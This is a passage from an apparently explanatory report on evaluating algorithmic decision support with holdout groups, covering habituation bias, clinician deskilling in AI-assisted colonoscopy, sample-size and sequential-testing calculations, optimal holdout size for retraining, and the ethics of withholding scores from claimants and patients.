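With *m* = 0.9 and *b* = 0.2, agreement in an experiment that shows half the recommendations is 10 percentage points lower than it would be if all were shown, so the estimate of the model's benefit is 8 points too low. In a holdout that shows 95% of recommendations, agreement is only one point lower and the estimate is 0.8 points too low.

The bias builds up gradually because nobody has a habit on the first case. If each new case makes up a tenth of a person's accumulated habit, the bias in a trial with 28 decisions per person and half the recommendations shown would be about 5 points instead of 8.

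Wang and Baiocchi also model two other ways behaviour might change. In alert fatigue, people agree less after they see wrong recommendations. In calibration, they learn to agree more with right recommendations and less with wrong ones. The table uses *m* = 0.9 and a carry-over strength of 0.2 in each case.

| Change in behaviour | Long-run bias | Half shown | 95% shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growing deference | −(1 − *p*)(2*m* − 1)*b* | −8 points | −0.8 points |
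| Alert fatigue | +(1 − *p*)(2*m* − 1)(1 − *m*)*b* | +0.8 points | +0.08 points |
| Calibration | −(1 − *p*)*b* | −10 points | −1 point |

Alert fatigue makes the tool look better in an experiment than it would be in full use, because participants have seen fewer of its mistakes. Growing deference and calibration make it look worse.

### What the bias formula assumes

The model's accuracy stays constant, each recommendation has the same chance of being right, and people are affected only by their own past cases. Agreement also has to stay above 0% and below 100%. The benefits office couldn't have a *b* of 0.2, for instance, because its staff already follow 90% of right recommendations.

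The formula for growing deference also assumes that habit increases agreement with right and wrong recommendations equally. Under that assumption, more deference improves decisions when the model is usually right. In the benefits office, habit hardly changes how often staff follow right recommendations but doubles how often they follow wrong ones. The habituation effect is therefore negative, and an experiment in which staff saw fewer recommendations would make the model look better than it is, rather than worse. An analyst can't tell the direction of the bias without knowing how much habit increases agreement with right recommendations and how much with wrong ones.

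Wang and Baiocchi also assume that there is no skilling effect, so past exposure to recommendations changes decisions only in cases where one is shown. A skilling effect adds a separate error, and showing more recommendations doesn't remove it. If skill loss grows in proportion to exposure, the three-point loss in the benefits office would inflate the measured gain by about 1.5 points when half the recommendations are shown and by nearly three when 95% are. With a small holdout, staff therefore decide shown cases almost as they would under full deployment, but their decisions in hidden cases differ most from those they would make if the model had never been introduced.

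The double wedge avoids these biases, but its estimates vary more by chance because it uses fewer decisions for each comparison and decisions by the same person tend to be similar. Wang and Baiocchi simulated growing deference and compared the total error of the two designs, combining bias and chance variation. In these simulations, the case-by-case design showed half of the recommendations, and the double wedge had lower total error only above a certain number of decision-makers.

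| Carry-over (*b*) | Decision-makers needed |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | about 3,678 |
| 0.1 | about 833 |
| 0.2 | about 175 |

With alert fatigue, it needed about 5,827 people even when carry-over was strong. An office with 40 caseworkers would therefore probably estimate the global effect better by randomising claims and accepting some bias. But randomising claims can't measure habituation or lost skill without strong assumptions about how behaviour changes. A double wedge would measure them, but with groups of three or four people the office could detect only very large effects.

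### When the share of cases shown changes behaviour

In *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, Raji and Liu consider how the share of cases in which a judge sees a score may directly affect her response to it. People like to decide similar cases in a similar way, so a judge who sees a score in only a few hearings may ignore it, whereas she might build it into her routine if she saw it in every hearing. An experiment that shows the score in half of the hearings therefore measures her response to an occasional score, while the court wants to know how she would respond to a permanent one.

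Their example has two identical judges, each with half the cases. In one design, both judges see the score in half of their own cases. In the other, one judge sees it every time and her colleague never does. The number of scores shown is the same, but the estimated effect on decisions differs by:

*a* × *d* / 2

Here *a* is the increase in a judge's probability of following the score as the share of cases in which she sees it rises from none to all, and *d* is the average difference between the score's recommendation and what she would otherwise decide. Suppose a judge follows 30% of the recommendations she disagrees with if she almost never sees the score, and 70% if she always sees it, so *a* is 0.4. If the score would raise her use of cash bail by 20 percentage points if she always followed it, the half-and-half design gives an effect of 10 points (50% of 20), and the design in which one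 judge always sees the score gives 14 (70% of 20).

A partial experiment can also overestimate the effect of full use, because a judge who can deal with only so many high-risk warnings may respond less as she sees more of them. She may also respond less as she learns of more mistakes in the score, but only if she finds out how earlier cases turned out soon enough to affect her next decisions, which is often impossible in bail hearings.

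Raji and Liu tried out their models on the Dane County data by simulating several judges in place of the real one. In one simulation, a judge ignored the score unless she saw it in more than 60% of her cases. Changing how many scores each judge saw altered the estimated effect on decisions by up to a factor of ten for non-white women, but hardly at all for white men. These results come from assumed behaviour, and Raji and Liu acknowledge that nobody has validated the models. The real judge in Dane County saw the score in about half of the cases and still moved towards its recommendations, so a strict 60% threshold can't describe that judge, though a more gradual response to exposure remains possible.

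Raji and Liu also point out a gap in the test for carry-over that researchers ran on the Wisconsin data. The test reshuffled the order in which the judge saw the scores but kept the overall share of cases with scores the same. It might detect whether one hearing influenced the next, but not whether the judge generally took the score less seriously because it appeared only half the time.

To test whether caseworkers respond differently when they see recommendations more often, the benefits office could randomly assign half of them to see recommendations on 70% of claims and the other half on 95%. It could then compare how the two groups decide claims where they see a recommendation. If the groups respond alike, the holdout's results are more likely to apply when recommendations are shown on every claim.

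### How quickly people stop reading alerts

Wang, Goh and colleagues (2022), in *Habit and Automaticity in Medical Alert Override*, used hospital records to study how a response can become routine. An alert at a hospital campus in Singapore asked doctors whether a patient still needed a urinary catheter, since a catheter left in too long can cause infection. The campus had built the alert itself, so none of the doctors had seen it before, and the records cover every response from the first one onwards.

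Between March 2017 and December 2018, 1,152 physicians received 66,049 of these alerts and dismissed 91.2% of them. They dismissed 72.5% of all alerts in under three seconds. The average time spent on an alert fell from 5.90 seconds at the first exposure to 2.43 seconds at the sixtieth.

Wang and colleagues gave each doctor a score for habit strength, which started at zero and moved towards 1 after every dismissal and towards 0 after every other response:

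new habit = old habit + *α* × (latest response − old habit)

The latest response is 1 for a dismissal and 0 for anything else, and *α* sets how fast the habit forms. With *α* at 0.05, a doctor who dismissed her first 20 alerts would have a habit strength of 0.64. An increase of one standard deviation in habit strength was associated with 64% to 81% higher odds of dismissing the next alert, depending on *α*. The pattern held from interns to senior specialists. The analysis compared doctors with themselves, so the pattern can't be explained just by some doctors dismissing everything.

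Habit is a plausible explanation but not the only one. The alert reappeared whenever a doctor reopened the record, unless someone had acknowledged it or ordered the catheter's removal. A doctor who had recently decided that the patient needed the catheter had no reason to reread the alert. Only doctors who saw the alert often reached a sixtieth one, so they may not be typical of the doctors included in the earlier averages. Wang and colleagues describe their result as an association, not as proof that habit causes dismissals.

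The study concerns habitual dismissal, the opposite of habitual deference, but in both cases people respond to a prompt without considering what it contains. A benefits office could look for signs of either in how long its caseworkers spend on each recommendation. Falling times alone wouldn't prove that caseworkers had stopped thinking, since people also get faster as they gain skill. The office would have more reason to worry if times fell while caseworkers followed a growing share of the model's wrong recommendations.

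### Do people lose the ability to work without the model?

The best-known evidence of lost skill in medicine comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced polyp-detection software in late 2021. As part of a randomised trial, the software then switched on or off automatically according to the date, so the doctors still did some examinations without it.

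Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The main measure was the share of examinations in which they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

| Period and type of examination | Examinations | Adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Three months before AI, unaided | 795 | 28.4% |
| Three months after AI arrived, unaided | 648 | 22.4% |
| Three months after AI arrived, with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

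Unaided adenoma detection fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower than before.

The measured benefit of AI depends on what a hidden case represents. A manager who compared only the examinations done after AI arrived would see a gain of about three points from using it, but detection with the software was about three points lower than detection before AI arrived. If the earlier period is a fair guide to what the doctors would have done without AI, the global effect is about −3 points and the skilling effect about −6. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the same thing may have happened in other randomised trials of these tools, where doctors who had become used to AI performed the unaided examinations.

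That reading depends on a non-randomised comparison over time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres had room for more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the analysis rose from 795 to 1,382, and the later patients were slightly younger and more often men. Statistical adjustment can account for age and sex, but the reason for the examination was unknown for 37% of the patients examined without AI. Detection also fell most at the two centres that had started with the highest rates, as would be expected if those rates had been partly luck. *Augmentation or erosion?* also lists seasonal variation as a possible explanation. Even the three-point gain with AI in the later period could be due to chance.

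If the fall is real, it may reflect reduced effort rather than lost skill. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who are used to AI become less motivated and focused when it is off, which might reverse sooner than a loss of skill. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after), so the doctors may mainly have missed growths that were less dangerous.

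Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) responded in the same journal with a letter that shares the study's main title, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. They argue that doctors may have moved their attention to other parts of the job, such as inspecting blind spots. They call this skill reallocation and consider it harmful only if hospitals let the remaining unaided skills lapse. In another letter there, Levartovsky and Kopylov worry more about trainees, who might never learn to search the bowel systematically. Budzyń and two colleagues replied that their study was meant to generate hypotheses and that proper trials should come next.

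*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), a later and larger study, did not find the effect. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The study measured the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

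| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Inexperienced doctors found more polyps with AI, but their adjusted unaided performance was about the same before and after they used it (odds ratio 1.03, 95% confidence interval 0.79 to 1.34). The result for experienced doctors was similar (0.93, 0.76 to 1.12). Their confidence interval just excludes a fall as large as the Polish estimate of 0.69, but not a smaller one.

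The Norwegian study also has weaknesses. Every doctor went through the phases in the same order, and there was no comparison group that worked without AI throughout. The inexperienced doctors had an average of about 17 months between the first and last phases and would probably have improved in that time anyway, so an unchanged detection rate could mean they learned less than they would have without AI. Three of them did only 14 to 25 examinations in the last phase. Pedersen and colleagues averaged performance over many examinations after AI was permanently removed, so if doctors recover within a few dozen examinations, the average would miss most of an initial loss. The Polish doctors kept alternating between days with AI and days without it, which is closer to how staff work in a permanent holdout.

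Smaller pieces of evidence suggest that doctors learn from using AI. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who trained with AI later performed better on their own than doctors who trained without it. But the study looked back at only six doctors, so differences between individuals could easily explain the result. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* takes a study by Okumura and colleagues as a reassuring sign that long-term use of AI in colonoscopy doesn't erode skill.

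Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals track performance with and without AI separately, and schedule regular work with the AI switched off so that staff stay in practice. A holdout can help with both, whether or not the Polish result holds up. In the benefits office, hidden claims would serve both purposes, but at 5% of the workload each caseworker would decide only about 12 claims a month on her own, and nobody knows whether that is enough to maintain a skill.

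## How large a holdout must be

The right size for a holdout depends on what the organisation wants to learn from it. If the benefits office hides the model's recommendation on 5% of its claims, it decides 500 claims a month without that advice. At that rate, the office can tell in about a month whether the advice improves decisions, but detecting a small change in a rare outcome could take more than three years.

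### Comparing two error rates

In the constructed example, staff make mistakes on 20% of hidden claims and 15% of shown ones. Chance could produce a gap like this in a small sample, so the office needs enough claims to tell the two explanations apart. The usual formula is:

total cases = 7.85 × [*e*₀(1 − *e*₀)/*q* + *e*₁(1 − *e*₁)/(1 − *q*)] / (*e*₀ − *e*₁)²

Here *e*₀ is the error rate in hidden cases, *e*₁ the error rate in shown cases, and *q* the share of cases that are hidden. The number 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)². The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, counting gaps in either direction. The 0.84 gives 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it is real.

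With half the claims hidden, the term in square brackets is 0.16/0.5 + 0.1275/0.5 = 0.575. Multiplying by 7.85 and dividing by 0.05² gives about 1,805 claims.

| Share hidden | Total claims needed | Hidden claims | Time needed | Extra mistakes in hidden claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,805 | 903 | 5 days | 45 |
| 20% | 3,012 | 602 | 9 days | 30 |
| 5% | about 10,500 | 523 | 1 month | 26 |
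| 1% | about 50,600 | 506 | 5 months | 25 |

Cutting the hidden share from 5% to 1% keeps only 17 claimants out of the hidden group and delays the answer by four months. The office needs about 500 hidden claims however many shown claims it has, because with fewer, chance variation among the hidden claims alone would make the comparison too imprecise.

The delay matters most if the model is doing harm. Suppose its accuracy has fallen to 70%, so that staff who see its advice make five more mistakes per 100 claims than staff who don't. By the time the office has enough data to detect this, staff will have made about 500 extra mistakes on shown claims with a 5% holdout, and about 2,500 with a 1% holdout. A very small holdout therefore protects a few people in the hidden group but exposes many more in the shown group to mistakes.

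While the model works, a permanent holdout also causes extra mistakes, about 25 a month if it covers 5% of claims and about five if it covers 1%. The office has to weigh the roughly 20 mistakes a month that the smaller holdout avoids against its slower warning.

A study has 80% power only for effects of at least 2.8 standard errors (1.96 + 0.84). With a standard error of about 3.5 points, the interim Dane County analysis by Ben-Michael and colleagues could reliably detect only gaps of about ten points or more. The full trial has about two and a half times as many cases, which would lower that threshold to about six points. Detecting a five-point gap would take about 7,300 hearings.

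### Missing outcomes and rare outcomes

The formula applies when the office learns whether every decision was right. If it audits only the claims it pays, it has to use the indirect comparison described earlier, which scores each claim 1, −1 or 0. These scores vary more than a record of right and wrong decisions, with a variance of 0.37 instead of 0.16 in hidden claims. The office then needs about 4,400 claims with an even split. With a 5% holdout it needs about 24,300, of which 1,217 are hidden, and getting an answer takes two and a half months.

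The office could instead fully investigate 903 hidden claims and 903 shown ones, both chosen at random. A 5% holdout supplies that many hidden claims in under two months, and the office wouldn't have to investigate the thousands of other shown claims.

Detecting a given relative change takes a far larger sample when the outcome is rare. If a hospital alert lowers the rate of a serious complication from 1.0% to 0.8%, a fall of one fifth, detecting the change takes about 35,000 patients in each of two equal groups. A fall from 20% to 16% is also one fifth, but detecting it takes only about 1,440 in each. The required number depends on the square of the absolute difference, which is 0.2 percentage points in the first case and 4 in the second.

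To detect a change from 1.0% to 0.8% with a 5% holdout, the benefits office would need about 405,000 claims, which would take 40 months to process. Few models stay unchanged for that long. An organisation in this position might do better to measure a more common event that leads to the rare outcome, though the kidney-injury trials show that a change in decisions doesn't guarantee a change in outcomes.

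### Disagreement needs fewer cases and deference needs more

Disagreement with the silent recommendation takes less work to monitor than error because it needs no audits. With 500 hidden claims in each month, the standard error of the difference between two months is 2.9 percentage points. If the model's accuracy fell to 70%, disagreement would rise from 26% to 38%. This rise is about four standard errors, so the office would almost certainly notice it in the first month.

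Small faults take much more data to detect. Reliably detecting the rise from 26% to 27.8% that the broken data feed caused would take about 9,500 hidden claims before the fault and as many after it, or 19 months of data on each side. Counting only the claims that staff refuse and the model would pay reduces this to about 3,700 claims on each side, which still takes over seven months to collect. A 5% holdout would therefore probably detect a large failure quickly but a small one late.

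Estimating *H*, the effect of showing a recommendation on agreement when the model is wrong, takes much more data. Only claims the model gets wrong help estimate it, and a model that is right 90% of the time gets about 50 of 500 hidden claims wrong. In the example *H* is 40 points, but an estimate from one month would have a margin of error of about 12 points.

Suppose deference grows and *H* rises from 40 to 50 points. To detect this, the office would need about 270 wrong recommendations among the hidden claims in each of the two periods it compares, which would take more than five months per period to collect. It would also have to investigate about ten claims for every wrong recommendation it found. A more accurate model would make the rise harder to detect, since a model that was right 98% of the time would produce only ten wrong recommendations a month in the hidden group.

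The office would need fewer claims if it assumed that unaided staff haven't changed. It could then look only at shown claims, where about 350 wrong recommendations in each period would be enough. Planting errors would also reduce the number needed, since every test claim with a wrong recommendation would count towards the estimate.

### When the same person decides many cases

The calculations so far treat claims as independent. But some caseworkers are more accurate than others, so decisions by the same caseworker tend to be similar in accuracy. If the office randomises caseworkers instead of claims, it learns much less from 250 decisions by one person than from 250 decisions by different people.

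Statisticians measure the resemblance with the intraclass correlation, or ICC, which is the share of all the variation that comes from differences between groups. The groups here are caseworkers. The design effect is the factor by which clustering increases the sample a study needs. *Variability in the performance of preventive services*, a protocol for a study of Spanish primary care, gives the standard formula:

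design effect = 1 + (*n* − 1) × ICC

where *n* is the average number of cases in each group. *Improving hand hygiene of young children with a digital intervention* applies it to a trial in day-care centres. With 30 children per centre and an ICC of 0.102, the design effect is 3.958, so the planned sample rose from 31 children to 123.

Even a small ICC matters when the groups are large. The Spanish protocol assumed an ICC of 0.05 and at least 2,500 people per primary care team. By the formula, 50,000 people in 20 such teams would provide about as much information as 400 unrelated people.

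The benefits office has 40 caseworkers, each deciding 250 claims a month. Suppose it gives the model to half of them.

| ICC | Typical difference between caseworkers' error rates and the average | Design effect | What a month's 10,000 claims are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4 points | 3.5 | about 2,870 claims |
| 0.05 | 9 points | 13.5 | about 740 claims |

The office needs the equivalent of 1,805 unrelated claims. With an ICC of 0.01, it reaches that number in under two weeks. With an ICC of 0.05, 40 caseworkers would provide the equivalent of at most 40/0.05 = 800 unrelated claims, however long the trial ran, because further claims from the same people add less and less information. The power would stay below 50%, so the office would need more caseworkers.

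Guittet, Giraudeau and Ravaud (2005) also note in *A priori postulated and real power in cluster randomized trials* that 80% power may be out of reach with few clusters, and they warn against underestimating the ICC. If the benefits office planned for an ICC of 0.01, it would stop after about 82 claims per caseworker. If the ICC turned out to be 0.05, the trial would have about 39% power instead of 80%, and the office might wrongly conclude that the model made no difference.

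A small holdout makes randomising by caseworker even less practical, because five per cent of 40 caseworkers is two people. With an ICC of only 0.01, the random choice of those two would add nearly three percentage points of uncertainty to the comparison, and including more claims would not reduce it.

Randomising by claim largely avoids the problem, because each caseworker then decides both shown and hidden claims. *Design effect in multicenter studies* (Vierron and Giraudeau, 2009) shows that the design effect depends on both the ICC and how unevenly the two groups are spread across centres. If every caseworker has the same share of hidden claims and the analysis compares claims within each caseworker, clustering can improve precision slightly. *Clustering in surgical trials* likewise recommends balancing the groups within each surgeon or hospital, which it finds best for sample size.

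This works if the office is asking about its present staff. To learn how other people would respond, the office still needs a good number of caseworkers, because some may benefit more from the model than others.

Randomising by claim also introduces the bias from habit, which more data won't remove. In simulations by Wang and Baiocchi, when habits carried over strongly from one case to the next, a longer experiment increased the total error of the case-by-case design because habits had more time to build up. When people learned to judge the algorithm better with practice, the double-wedge design had the lower total error only with more than about 1,247 decision-makers when carry-over was weak (0.05), or more than about 260 when it was moderate (0.1). The office has 40.

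### Checking the results every month

Managers with a permanent holdout are tempted to check the results every month and act when the gap becomes significant. Each check adds to the risk of a false alarm. If the model makes no difference and the office tests all the data collected so far at the 5% level every month, it has roughly a one in five chance of at least one false alarm in a year. If it tests each month's claims separately, the chance is 46%.

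A sequential correction deals with this by demanding stronger evidence at each look, so that the overall risk stays at 5%. Two standard versions are the Pocock and O'Brien–Fleming rules. For five equally spaced looks, they require the gap to reach this many standard errors:

| Look | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.41 | 4.56 |
| 2 | 2.41 | 3.23 |
| 3 | 2.41 | 2.63 |
| 4 | 2.41 | 2.28 |
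| 5 | 2.41 | 2.04 |
| Most claims needed with a 5% holdout | about 12,900 | about 10,800 |

The O'Brien–Fleming rule needs only about 3% more claims than a single test, but it allows early stopping only for a very large effect. The Pocock rule needs up to 23% more and is more likely to detect serious harm at the first or second look. An office that worries mainly about harm might prefer the Pocock rule, or use a lower threshold for harm than for benefit. A gap that crosses the threshold early is probably an overestimate, because gaps inflated by chance are more likely to cross it.

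Both rules assume a final analysis, which a permanent holdout doesn't have. The office could start a new series of analyses each year and accept a 5% risk of a false alarm per year. The running chart described earlier already allows for repeated checks of the model's errors.

### Failures that affect only a small group

A holdout that is large enough for the whole office may be too small to detect a failure that affects only some claimants. Suppose self-employed claimants make 2% of claims, or 200 a month, and a change in tax forms lowers the model's accuracy on those claims from 90% to 50%. If staff respond to recommendations as before, they now decide 65% of these claims correctly when they see the recommendation, compared with 80% when they don't.

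The office's overall figures barely change. Disagreement in hidden claims rises from 26% to 26.5%, and the measured benefit of the model falls from 5 points to 4.6. Managers would still conclude, correctly, that the model helps on average, even though it causes about 30 extra mistakes a month on claims from self-employed people.

Looking at the group separately is slow because a 5% holdout includes only ten of its claims a month. Detecting a rise in disagreement from 26% to 50% takes about 60 holdout claims before the change and 60 after it, so the office would need six months of data after the change. The share hidden can differ between types of claim, so the office could shorten the wait by hiding the recommendation on 30% of this group's claims, which would provide 60 a month.

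The office first has to think of checking this group. If it checks 20 groups at the 5% level, it has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm when nothing is wrong. Correcting for 20 tests nearly doubles the number of claims needed in each group. It therefore makes sense to name a few groups in advance, chosen because the model has little data on them or because a mistake would hurt them most, and to treat an apparent problem in any other group as a reason to investigate.

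### Size as a trade-off

The calculations above ask how many hidden cases are enough to detect an effect. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues start from a different purpose, which is to retrain a score on cases it hasn't influenced. A larger holdout leaves more people without the score now, but produces a better score for everyone who receives it later. They write the total cost as:

total cost = *k*₁*n* + *k*₂(*n*)(*N* − *n*)

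Here *N* is the number of people in the period and *n* is the number held out. The average cost is *k*₁ for a person without a score and *k*₂(*n*) for a person whose care is guided by a score trained on *n* held-out people. The cost can be anything the organisation wants to reduce, such as cases of a disease or the combined expense of illness and treatment. The organisation holds out people at the end of one period and uses the retrained score for people in the next.

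Holding out one more person is worthwhile if the improvement, summed over everyone who will receive the score, exceeds the loss to that person. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues prove that, under four conditions, exactly one holdout size minimises the total loss.

- The cost for a person without a score doesn't depend on how many people are held out.
- More training data always makes the score more useful.
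- A score trained on enough people is better than no score, and a score trained on too few is worse than none.
- Each additional person improves the score by less than the one before.

Under these conditions, the best holdout is larger than the break-even size, at which the new score becomes as good as no score. Below the break-even size, everyone who received the score would be worse off than the people who didn't.

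The conditions don't always hold. With some complex models, error falls, rises and then falls again as training data grows, so the total cost can have two low points. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues simulated this case and compared two ways of finding the best size. One fits a smooth curve to *k*₂(*n*). The other, emulation, estimates the total cost at selected sizes and fits a more flexible curve. The smooth-curve method chose a size between the two low points, where the cost was much higher, while emulation found both. When the smooth curve had the right shape, that method gave more precise estimates. They suggest using both methods and preferring emulation if the answers differ. Their R package *OptHoldoutSize* has tools for estimating the best size and its margin of error.

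Staff might also learn how the score behaves and apply what they learn to people without one, which would break the first condition. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues consider this a minor concern because a lasting change in practice is part of the new conditions that the next score has to predict. That is reasonable when the holdout is used for retraining, but when it is used to measure the effect of advice, this learning contaminates the holdout group.

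The hardest quantity to estimate is *k*₂(*n*), because it concerns scores nobody has built yet. An organisation could give some people scores trained on less data and see how those people fare, but Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues call this ethically tenuous and expensive. They suggest that costs usually rise roughly in line with the score's average squared error. The analyst can train the score on samples of different sizes from existing unaffected data, measure how the error shrinks, and convert error into cost using a few direct estimates or expert opinion.

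### Why the best share shrinks as the population grows

If the score's squared error falls in proportion to 1/*n*, the best size has a simple formula. Measure costs as the excess over a perfect score, so that *k*₂(*n*) = *c*/*n* for some constant *c*. The total cost is then *k*₁*n* + *cN*/*n* − *c*, which is lowest when:

*n* = √(*cN*/*k*₁)

The ratio *c*/*k*₁ is the break-even size, because a score trained on that many people costs exactly *k*₁ per person. Suppose it is 100.

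| People in the period (*N*) | Best holdout | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 10% |
| 40,000 | 2,000 | 5% |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 1% |

An organisation that makes decisions about four times as many people needs a holdout only twice as large. Holding out a fixed percentage, such as 5%, would therefore give some organisations too small a holdout and others too large a one.

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues also compare strategies as the population grows. If the organisation never updates the score, or retrains it on people the score has influenced, the total excess cost grows at least in proportion to *N*. With a holdout and increasingly frequent updates, it can grow more slowly, in proportion to *N* to the power of two thirds, and each holdout grows as the cube root of *N*. These results apply to very large populations and assume that risk changes gradually, so they offer little guidance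 for a small office.

### The pre-eclampsia example

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues calculated a holdout size for ASPRE, the pre-eclampsia score. They assumed a population of 5 million with 80,000 pregnancies a year and an update every five years, which gives *N* = 400,000 pregnancies between updates. Doctors would give aspirin to the 10% of women at highest estimated risk, and harm is measured as the number of women who develop pre-eclampsia.

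The researchers didn't have the original data, so they estimated how the score improves with more data by using synthetic records designed to resemble the real ones. Their answer changed between versions of the paper.

| Method | Preprint of August 2023 | Accepted manuscript |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth curve | 10,271 (90% interval 8,103 to 12,438) | 12,684 (90% interval 10,811 to 14,556) |
| Emulation | 13,313 | 13,313 |

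The accepted manuscript recommends a holdout of around 12,000, although its abstract still says around 10,000. Either is about 3% of pregnancies.

The exact size matters little, because total harm barely changes near the best size. In the 2023 preprint, the expected number of pre-eclampsia cases over five years was 8,172 with a holdout of 10,271, and in both versions it was 8,164 with a holdout of 13,313. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues advise erring on the large side, because harm rises slowly if the holdout is too large but can rise quickly if it is too small.

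Being held out also looks only slightly worse than receiving the score. In the accepted manuscript, the risk is 2.35% for women without a score and 2.03% for women with the retrained score, so holding out 12,684 women would lead to about 41 extra cases.

Even that gap is probably too large, because the two risks come from populations with different rates of pre-eclampsia. The 2.35% comes from a study in which 2.7% of women developed the condition, and the 2.03% from data in which about 2.5% did. Using the same starting rate for both would shrink the gap from 0.32 points to roughly 0.1. Each woman held out would then face less added risk, so the best holdout would be larger. The assumed effect of aspirin is also unclear, because the text describes it as reducing risk to 63% of the untreated level, but the formula multiplies the risk by 0.37. A health service can follow the example's method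 but should redo the calculation with its own data before choosing a holdout size.

### A holdout for retraining may be too small to detect harm

The trade-off formula omits the value of finding out whether the score helps. It assumes that a well-trained score is better than none, but an organisation monitoring for harm wants to test that assumption.

The two sizes can be far apart, as the pre-eclampsia figures show. Suppose hospitals randomly hold out 12,684 of the 80,000 pregnancies in the last year before an update. If the score lowers the risk from 2.35% to 2.03%, comparing the two groups would have about a 60% chance of detecting the reduction. A holdout of about 24,000 would raise that chance to 80%. If the true reduction is closer to 0.1 percentage points, the chance with a holdout of 12,684 is only slightly more than 10%.

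Detecting harm also requires different timing from updating a score. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues recommend holding people out late in the five-year period, so that the new score is trained on recent cases. A score that became harmful in the second year could then go unnoticed until the fifth. To detect harm early, an organisation needs to hide the score in some cases every month.

The benefits office could use the same hidden claims to measure the effect of its current model and to train the next one, but it would need new hidden claims to check the retrained model.

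## Who bears the cost: ethics, consent and law

Claimants in the holdout didn't choose to be in it. In the constructed example, an entitled claimant has a 20% chance of a wrong refusal if the caseworker decides without the recommendation, and a 15% chance if she sees it. Hiding the recommendation on 5% of claims leads to about 18 extra wrong refusals a month. The office also makes about seven extra payments to people who aren't entitled, but those claimants lose nothing unless the office later asks for the money back.

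The holdout mostly benefits people outside it. It protects claimants in the shown group if the model fails, and it supplies data for a better model later. If the model has already failed, claimants in the holdout are better off than those in the shown group, because the model's advice misleads the staff who see it.

### Why refusing a holdout can be worse

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues accept that holdouts look ethically tenuous in medicine, but argue that the alternatives are often worse because they affect everyone, while a holdout confines the loss to the people in it. If risks change and nobody updates a score, it becomes less accurate. Retraining it on cases it has influenced makes it misleading in a different way.

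Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues compare these strategies with an imaginary "oracle", which can train on people unaffected by the score without withholding it from anyone. With regular and fairly frequent updates, the ratio of the holdout strategy's total cost to the oracle's approaches one as the population grows. The other strategies remain worse by some fixed proportion. The researchers conclude that there is an ethical duty to at least consider a holdout.

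The argument applies only if risks drift, since a good score in a stable population needs no update. It also depends on a more accurate score leading to better outcomes, which the kidney-injury trials give some reason to doubt.

Adding up the harms of a holdout also hides who suffers them. The harms fall on people held out at the end of one period, while the retrained score helps people in the next. A woman held out from the pre-eclampsia score may never be pregnant again, so she may get nothing in return. A total also treats one family's loss of its rent money as equal to many small delays that add up to the same amount.

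Finally, the calculation requires the cost of withholding a single score to be finite. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues acknowledge that in some settings it is unacceptable for even one person to go without a score, so a less accurate one has to be used. They find holdouts easier to defend where the outcome isn't life-threatening and ordinary practice already catches most cases, as with tooth decay.

One reply to the complaint about unfairness is that everyone faces the same odds before the draw. In the benefits office, a 5% holdout adds a quarter of a percentage point to each claimant's risk of a mistaken decision, or about 300 extra mistakes a year. A failed model causes about 475 more mistakes a month on the shown claims than switching it off would. The holdout therefore prevents more mistakes than it causes if it shortens undetected failures by an average of more than about 19 days a year.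 A claimant could reasonably accept those terms in advance, though this is little comfort to someone who has just been wrongly refused.

### Random, clustered and voluntary holdouts

Chislett and colleagues compare three ways of choosing who is held out, using four standard principles of medical ethics.

| | Simple random | Clustered (whole hospitals or areas) | Voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit | Some patients lose a useful score, but the next model is better for everyone | The same trade-off, with equal care inside each cluster but a "postcode lottery" between clusters | Patients knowingly give up the score, but a biased sample makes the next model worse |
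| Avoiding harm | Acceptable only if the risk to those held out is small | Same | Consent does not excuse serious harm |
| Autonomy | Patients get no choice about the score | Same, though a whole cluster could be consulted | Patients choose, and can withdraw |
| Fairness | No group is systematically over-selected | The chosen clusters may over-represent some groups | Groups that volunteer more bear more of the harm, and the model may serve the others worse |

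Asking for volunteers can also create unfair pressure. Chislett and colleagues worry that doctors might push patients to agree, or that members of an under-represented group might feel obliged to volunteer so that the next model works for people like them.

Randomising whole hospitals or other clusters instead of individual patients seems to have only a modest ethical advantage. Some think it may offer extra protection because patients get the same care as others in their cluster, but a patient in a held-out hospital loses as much as one held out individually. An organisation with few sites also gets a much less precise comparison.

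#### How consent biases the sample

Suppose half the office's claims are simple and half are complex. Unaided staff are right on 90% of simple claims and 70% of complex ones, while staff who see the recommendation are right on 93% and 77%. Across all claims, this gives the usual 80% for unaided staff and 85% for those who see the recommendation.

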